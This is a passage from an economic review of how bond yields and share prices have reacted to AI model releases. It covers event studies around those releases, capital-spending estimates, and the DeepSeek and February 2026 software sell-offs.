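This would remove the implausible total, but it is hard to see why similar technologies should move yields in opposite directions. Björkegren suggests that open models might let many more companies build their own AI systems, and so increase borrowing, but this is only one of several possible explanations he offers. The rise around open releases was also less robust than the fall around closed releases or the difference between the two groups. In several checks, including those that adjust for other news, he couldn't clearly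 distinguish the rise from the trend.

Some open and closed releases were also only days apart. Llama 2 came out a week after Claude 2, and gpt-oss two days before GPT-5. The regression has to split yield changes from the same days between a closed effect and an open one, so if it underestimates one, it tends to overestimate the other. Björkegren's standard errors allow for this in principle, but they are slightly too small. In his tests with fake dates, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 91–92% of the time.

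Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved Metaculus's AGI date earlier and those that moved it later. This seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi, but his comparison includes open models. If faster progress lowers yields around closed releases and raises them around open ones, the two effects will offset each other in the comparison. His estimates for closed models alone suggest that yields fall more when the date moves earlier, but he calls them extremely imprecise.

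Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample. The decline in yields was still concentrated around releases that moved the forecast AGI date earlier, but the result was less statistically significant. This only partly tests Björkegren's result, because the expanded sample leaves out Alibaba, Mistral and the open models from Google and OpenAI.

### Three days instead of sixty-one

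Christensen and Rudebusch object that long windows pick up too much unrelated economic news. They argue that investors with money at stake have good reason to work out quickly what a new model means. Their August 2026 study therefore uses only the day before each release, the release day and the day after. It covers 26 of the release dates, up to September 2025, and adds up all the changes in yields on those days.

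Four estimates of the natural real rate each fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points across the AI windows. Each estimate comes from a model meant to remove the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds. Counting all days, the estimates rose by 96 to 147 basis points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

Ordinary yields fell further in these short windows. The ten-year yield fell by an average of 1.32 basis points a day over 75 days, a total of about one percentage point, or nearly 4 basis points per release. The bond manager PIMCO found a similar total for an inflation-adjusted forward rate, which fell by about 100 basis points over 43 release days since 2023, even though it rose by about 100 over the whole period. These totals are more plausible than 3 points.

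Much of the fall may come from changes in the premiums for risk and for how easily bonds can be sold, rather than from lower expected interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of the natural rate fell by an average of 28 basis points, while the real forward yield for the same future years fell by 63. Changes in these premiums would account for the difference. PIMCO, using a Federal Reserve model, also attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds. Investors might accept a smaller premium because they want safe assets, even if their growth forecasts haven't changed.

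Short windows don't rule out coincidence either. The natural rate estimates also fell by 6 to 39 basis points in three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings, from the same low points, so falls of this size across a few dozen short windows aren't unique to AI. Most of the AI results are significant only at the 10% level.

The release dates are open to dispute. Christensen and Rudebusch moved Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024, based on Google's own record of changes. The windows of 15 trading days around those two dates do not overlap. Andrews and Farboodi dated Grok 1.5 to March 2024 in the first version of their paper and to May in the latest. They also replaced the full release of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 with its preview in September. With only about 30 events, a few such choices could noticeably change the results.

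### News, overreaction or coincidence?

Much of the fall in yields happens before the public can use the model. Andrews and Farboodi estimate that yields begin to drop 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Björkegren estimates that by the day before a closed release, the 30-year yield has fallen by 12.2 of the eventual 17.6 basis points.

Leaks could explain some of the early fall in yields, since testers and business partners often know about a model in advance. But a leak important enough to move government bonds should be even more useful to Nvidia traders, and Nvidia's shares show no matching movement. The releases could also have happened to follow other news that lowered yields. Three of the 30 releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023, so a single bond rally in those weeks could have affected the results for all three.

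The consistent direction is also surprising, because good and bad surprises should roughly balance if bond prices already reflect what investors know. An average fall in yields over three years would require a run of surprises in the same direction. That is possible, since forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI progress during these years. It would also fit the fact that the fall was concentrated around releases that moved the forecast AGI date earlier.

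Investors might also demand an extra return for holding bonds while important news is due, which would make prices rise on average when the news arrives. But this effect appears far too small to explain the fall in yields. Andrews and Farboodi cite earlier research that puts the extra return on government bonds at about 3 basis points on days with major economic announcements. A 10 basis point fall in a ten-year bond's yield is a return of about 100 basis points.

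If releases brought important news, yields should also move more than usual around them, in either direction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) expected unusually large changes with no consistent direction, but found changes of ordinary size that tended to be downward. However, this test could easily miss a real effect. With a standard deviation of 33 basis points, the average absolute change over a window is about 26 basis points. If releases lowered yields by an average of 12 basis points, that figure would rise only to about 28.

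There is no evidence that investors briefly overreacted. If they had, yields would have recovered at least partly, but they were still lower 30 trading days after a release. A slower recovery would be hard to detect because investors have usually had one or two more models to react to by then.

Yields fell around closed releases in all three event studies, but the studies use many of the same dates and bonds, so they aren't independent evidence. A small real effect exaggerated by chance is at least as plausible as an effect of 10 basis points or more. If the standard error is 6 basis points, an average fall must be about 12 basis points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A true effect of 4 basis points, close to the fall per release in the three-day windows, would be significant only if chance made the measured fall about three times as large.

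### What more releases would show

Halving the standard error would take about four times as many releases, or 120 in all, and more if their windows overlap. The existing methods can be tested on new data before then. Only seven of the 30 dates came after Andrews and Farboodi posted their first version in July 2025, and the latest sample stops in December 2025. If economists first fix the list of laboratories, the windows and the rule for choosing dates, the releases since July 2026 can provide a fairer test.

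If the original result was a coincidence, the average fall in yields should be close to zero in the new sample. If investors were responding to faster progress, yields should again fall mainly around releases that move the AGI date earlier. If Björkegren's explanation is right, yields should also rise around new open models, including those released weeks before or after any closed model. To detect overreaction, economists would need to follow yields for several months, which is practical only if they can separate out the effects of later releases.

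Researchers could also study AI news that arrives without a launch campaign, such as an outside evaluator's report or a new research result. Fewer people probably know about such news in advance than about a typical product launch, so a window of a day or two might be enough.

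## AI share prices and two sudden sell-offs

Beliefs about AI should affect AI companies' shares more directly than government bonds, because most of these companies' value depends on how AI develops. Yet Andrews and Farboodi found no clear share-price pattern around model releases. Even when AI shares move sharply, it is hard to tell from the move when investors expect transformative AI.

The price of a share in an AI company combines investors' beliefs about how large AI's profits will be, how much of them the company will keep, when they will arrive and how much investors will value money by then. At a discount rate of 10% a year, every 7.3 years of delay halves the present value of a profit, so $400 billion in 15 years is worth about the same today as $200 billion in a little under eight years. An investor who expects AI early but thinks rivals will take most of the profits may pay the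 same price as one who expects it late but thinks the company will keep most of them.

*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) estimates the revenue needed to justify the prices in two private funding rounds, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. If investors require a return of 15% a year and the companies eventually turn 25% of revenue into free cash, their combined revenue must reach $2.79 trillion a year by the tenth year. With a 10% return and a 40% margin, it must reach only $733 billion. The same prices fit revenue forecasts that differ by a factor of almost four. In the first case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash that arrives after year ten.

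It is just as unclear who will keep the profits. Peterson points out that when AI helps a company develop a drug, the AI provider might earn only its usual fees, or it might also get royalties or a stake in the business. Shares can also be expensive for reasons unrelated to AI's progress. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) lists low discount rates and buyers who simply expect to resell at a higher price.

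Share prices are more useful for showing which companies investors associate with AI. Apple's shares fell in June 2025 after its AI announcements disappointed investors, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). Months later, when investors worried about an AI bubble, Apple held up better than several other technology giants. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that firms with greater AI exposure in September 2025 later increased their capital spending more. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 9.6% more spending.

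### Buying AI shares out of fear

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) gives a reason why fear of AI might raise AI share prices. AI could suddenly make the economy much more productive, with most of the gains going to founders and early investors whose stakes the public can't buy. Ordinary households would then lose income just as listed AI companies did well. Shares in those companies therefore work like insurance against that loss, and households will pay extra for them.

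In Chen's main example, such a "singularity" raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their earlier level, compared with 1.2 times for other companies. At the assumed risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before (1/0.75⁴), so AI shares pay their largest dividends when households most need the money.

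The table gives share prices in this example as multiples of yearly dividends:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a 20% risk that it kills everyone | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The possibility of extinction lowers the premium because insurance is worthless to investors who don't survive to use it. Even without that possibility, the premium is a poor guide to when investors expect a singularity. If the chance of one is a constant 1% a year, the median arrival date is 69 years away. AI shares can therefore trade at twice the multiple of other shares while investors think a singularity probably won't happen in the next 50 years.

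This mechanism works in the model, but there is little evidence that it works in practice. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, partly because of higher earnings. The people with the most to fear from AI may also own few shares, in which case their fears hardly affect the price.

Chen had AI agents write the paper from a page-and-a-half outline and describes its errors in a preface. One proposition, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as stated, but the pricing result doesn't depend on it.

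### Inferring growth from capital spending

Companies also reveal their beliefs about AI when they build data centres. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle totalled $155 billion in 2022, and they project $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027. They ask how much more productive AI equipment must have become for spending on this scale to break even.

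They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so maintaining a stock worth $620 billion takes $155 billion a year. If productivity jumps by a factor m, the companies want m times as much equipment. Buying the extra and then replacing a quarter of the larger stock every year would cost 620 × (1.75m − 0.75) billion dollars from 2024 to 2027. Actual and projected spending for those years totals $2,452 billion, which gives an m of about 2.7. The estimate for 2027 makes up more than 40% of that total, and if spending that year only matched 2026, m would be about 2.4.

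On its own, this jump adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030. The paper's larger gains come from assuming a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. One more jump raises the total gain to about 20%, and two raise it to 58%. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and they cite Metaculus's AGI forecast among their reasons. Their scenarios therefore aren't independent evidence for the crowd's dates.

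Their long-run growth rate of about 7% a year comes from share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of the index's price. If investors require a real return of about 8%, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year to provide the rest. But nobody can observe the required return directly, and if it is only 6%, growth of 5% is enough. The calculation also ignores cash returned through share buybacks, so it overstates the implied growth. The same dividend figure shows a weakness in Chen's example, because the whole index traded at about 94 times dividends, while even AI shares in the example reach only 26.5 times.

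Managers could also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare this risk to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more capacity than customers wanted. Each company may also be spending to win a market that only one of them can win. When the researchers assume that every company expects to be the sole survivor, the implied jump is still large, ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. But these figures show only what managers would have to believe for their spending to make sense.

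### The DeepSeek sell-off, day by day

In January 2025, Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any American company had before, after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model called R1. The main events were:

- **Late December 2024:** DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1. It said that building V3 had taken two months and less than $6 million, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.
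- **Monday 20 January 2025:** DeepSeek published R1 as an open-weight model. American stock markets were closed for a holiday.
- **21–24 January:** Nvidia overtook Apple during the week to become the most valuable listed company. It closed on Friday at $142.62, according to Fintool.
- **25–26 January:** DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.
- **Monday 27 January:** Nvidia fell 17% to about $118. The Edge Singapore puts the loss at $589 billion, more than double the previous record of $279 billion. Broadcom also fell 17%, and Oracle fell 14%.
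- **Tuesday 28 January:** Nvidia recovered part of the loss.
- **Mid-February:** Nvidia had regained most of it.

Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025. By late January 2026, its shares were 58% above their price after the sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026) and about 31% above their price before it.

### New facts or sudden attention?

By 27 January, R1 had been public for a week and the claim about V3's cost for about a month. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that week, Dario Amodei wrote that V3 was "the real innovation" and should have made people take notice a month earlier. Between R1's release and 27 January, attention changed much more than the technical facts did. According to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), machine-learning specialists noticed R1 immediately, while broader public attention peaked on 27 January.

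Investors may still have learned something during the week. DeepSeek had reported its own costs, and Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, writes that prices moved only after outside analyses and the first data on adoption had circulated. Investors can sensibly ignore an unverified claim at first and act on it once other people have tested the model. The app's popularity was also new information, though it was better evidence about competition between chatbots than about demand for chips.

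A later release suggests that inattention explains part of the delay. When the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, share prices moved almost at once, perhaps because investors had learned to watch Chinese laboratories. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% around each release, but Nvidia fell only 4.6% around the second. The largest falls were at two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, Zhipu AI (35.1%) and MiniMax (17.1%).

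That difference makes sense given the models' prices. R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, so it raised doubts about how many chips AI would need. K3 was only moderately cheaper to run than the leading American models, so it mainly threatened other laboratories. The comparison is rough because, as Taboga warns, the July window also included renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares.

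### Was a 17% fall reasonable?

Investors had a coherent reason to sell chip shares. If a good reasoning model needed far fewer chips than they had assumed, AI companies might cut their orders. Other price movements were consistent with this explanation. Between 24 and 27 January, semiconductor shares worldwide fell 12%, while Meta, which buys chips, rose 1.9%. Zhao (2025) found in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* that American firms with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure, as they should if the tools had become cheaper. Shares in power companies also fell, as they should if fewer chips would use less electricity.

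The size of the fall is harder to defend. Suppose an Nvidia share is worth $150 if demand for chips stays strong and $70 if it turns out weak. With a 10% chance of weak demand, the share is worth $142, close to its price on 24 January. With a 40% chance, it is worth $118, where it closed on 27 January. To raise their estimate from 10% to 40%, investors would need evidence that was six times as likely to appear if demand was going to be weak as if it was going to be strong.

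The evidence from DeepSeek was probably much weaker than that. Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 worse than the best American models by roughly a factor of two, so a training cost about one-eighth that of year-old American models would have been normal. He runs a rival laboratory and was defending export controls on chips, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. If investors already expected costs to fall this fast, DeepSeek's figures should hardly have changed their forecast of chip demand.

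Cheaper AI can also increase demand for chips. If each task needs a tenth as many chips, total demand still rises when customers want more than ten times as many tasks. Analysts at Cantor made a version of this argument on the day of the fall and recommended buying Nvidia shares, and Fortune (2025) raised the same possibility. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI models, rose 14-fold in the year after R1's release, although some of that growth came from OpenRouter's own rising popularity. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

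These figures weren't available in January 2025, but investors knew then that cheaper AI might raise or lower chip demand. That uncertainty was a reason for a smaller reaction than a 17% fall.

### The software sell-off of February 2026

Software shares fell several times in February 2026. One fall came on Monday 23 February, the day after the investment research firm Citrini Research published a fictional scenario set in 2028 in which AI puts many office workers out of a job. A scenario like this may contain arguments investors hadn't considered, but it provides no new evidence of what AI can do.

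There was also real news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) cites a Reuters report that IBM shares had their steepest one-day fall since 2000 after Anthropic said AI could modernise COBOL, an old programming language that many banks and insurers still rely on. Companies such as IBM earn money by maintaining and replacing these systems.

Gong compares eight of these service companies, and 16 financial companies that may depend on old systems, with seven large software and infrastructure companies. The main event date is Tuesday 24 February. Relative to the software group, the service companies fell 6.4% from Monday to Wednesday and the financial companies 2.6%. Almost the whole fall happened on Monday, when the service companies lost about 5.5% and the financial companies 2.9%. Over Tuesday and Wednesday, the service companies fell only 0.9% and the financial companies gained 0.3%.

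IBM alone can't explain this, since even a 20% fall in one of eight companies lowers their average by only 2.5 percentage points. The COBOL news can't easily explain the fall in financial companies' shares, since these companies should benefit if it becomes cheaper to modernise their systems. Citrini's scenario fits better, because lenders would suffer if many office workers lost their jobs. But the study can't separate the effect of the scenario from that of other news.

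As with DeepSeek, some of the COBOL news was public well before the largest fall in share prices. Anthropic had promoted its coding tool for modernising old financial systems in a webinar in August 2025. It held another webinar for service companies on 27 January 2026, and their shares fell 2.2% relative to the software group around that date.

Gong's study is poorly suited to measuring a fall in software shares, because its comparison group includes Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow. If all software shares had fallen 5% together, the method would have shown no fall. Trading volume in the comparison group rose almost as much as in the service companies, which suggests that the news affected it too. Gong also chose 24 February partly because it produced the clearest differences between companies, which makes chance differences more likely to look important.

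The shares didn't recover quickly. Over the seven trading days from 19 to 27 February, the service companies lost 7.6% relative to the software group and the financial companies lost 4.8%, more than in the three-day window. Around 5 March, when Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs, the service companies barely moved and the financial companies fell another 3.1%. But war with Iran had begun on 28 February and could have affected banks and software companies differently. Gong doesn't follow the shares beyond these windows, so the study can't show how much of the loss they had recovered a month or six months later.

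### The same standard for both

| | DeepSeek, 27 January 2025 | Software and services, 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Nvidia −17%; S&P 500 −1.5% | Service companies −5.5% and financial companies −2.9%, relative to large software companies |
| New facts | Outside analyses and app downloads; R1 a week old, V3's cost claim a month old | Anthropic's COBOL announcement; similar uses promoted since August 2025; Citrini's scenario was fiction |
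| Reversal | Partial the next day, mostly complete by mid-February | No net recovery by 27 February |

By this standard, the evidence of overreaction is stronger for Nvidia. Its fall was larger, most of the facts predated it, and the shares recovered much of the loss within weeks. The fall in service companies' shares looks easier to justify, since a tool that does their work cheaply threatens their revenue. The fall in financial companies' shares is harder to justify because the one clear piece of news should have helped them.

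DeepSeek's release meant that capable AI had become cheaper, and Anthropic's announcement meant that AI could do more kinds of work. Both would, if anything, bring AGI closer, so neither sell-off suggests that investors had come to expect AGI later.

Nvidia's recovery alone doesn't prove that investors overreacted. In the example with share values of $150 and $70, suppose $118 was the right price after the news. There was a 60% chance that demand would turn out strong and the share would rise to $150, and a 40% chance that it would fall to $70, so the average outcome was $118. Someone who checked a year later would probably see a full recovery, even though nobody had overreacted.

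This is a problem for judgments made in hindsight. Insurance Journal reports that, a year after the event, Demis Hassabis, whose company competes with DeepSeek, described a "massive overreaction". By then everyone had seen a year of strong growth at Nvidia. The rebound on 28 January is better evidence of an overreaction, because less had changed overnight. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported that day that Wall Street considered the reaction overdone. But a rebound can also follow a good argument that many investors hadn't heard the day before.

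Economists could run a fairer test by using a rule fixed in advance to select every large fall that followed AI news, then measuring the average return over the next month and the next six months. If investors overreact, the shares should on average do better than similar ones afterwards. If monthly returns relative to similar shares have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, economists would need more than 20 independent sell-offs for an average rebound of five points to be statistically significant.
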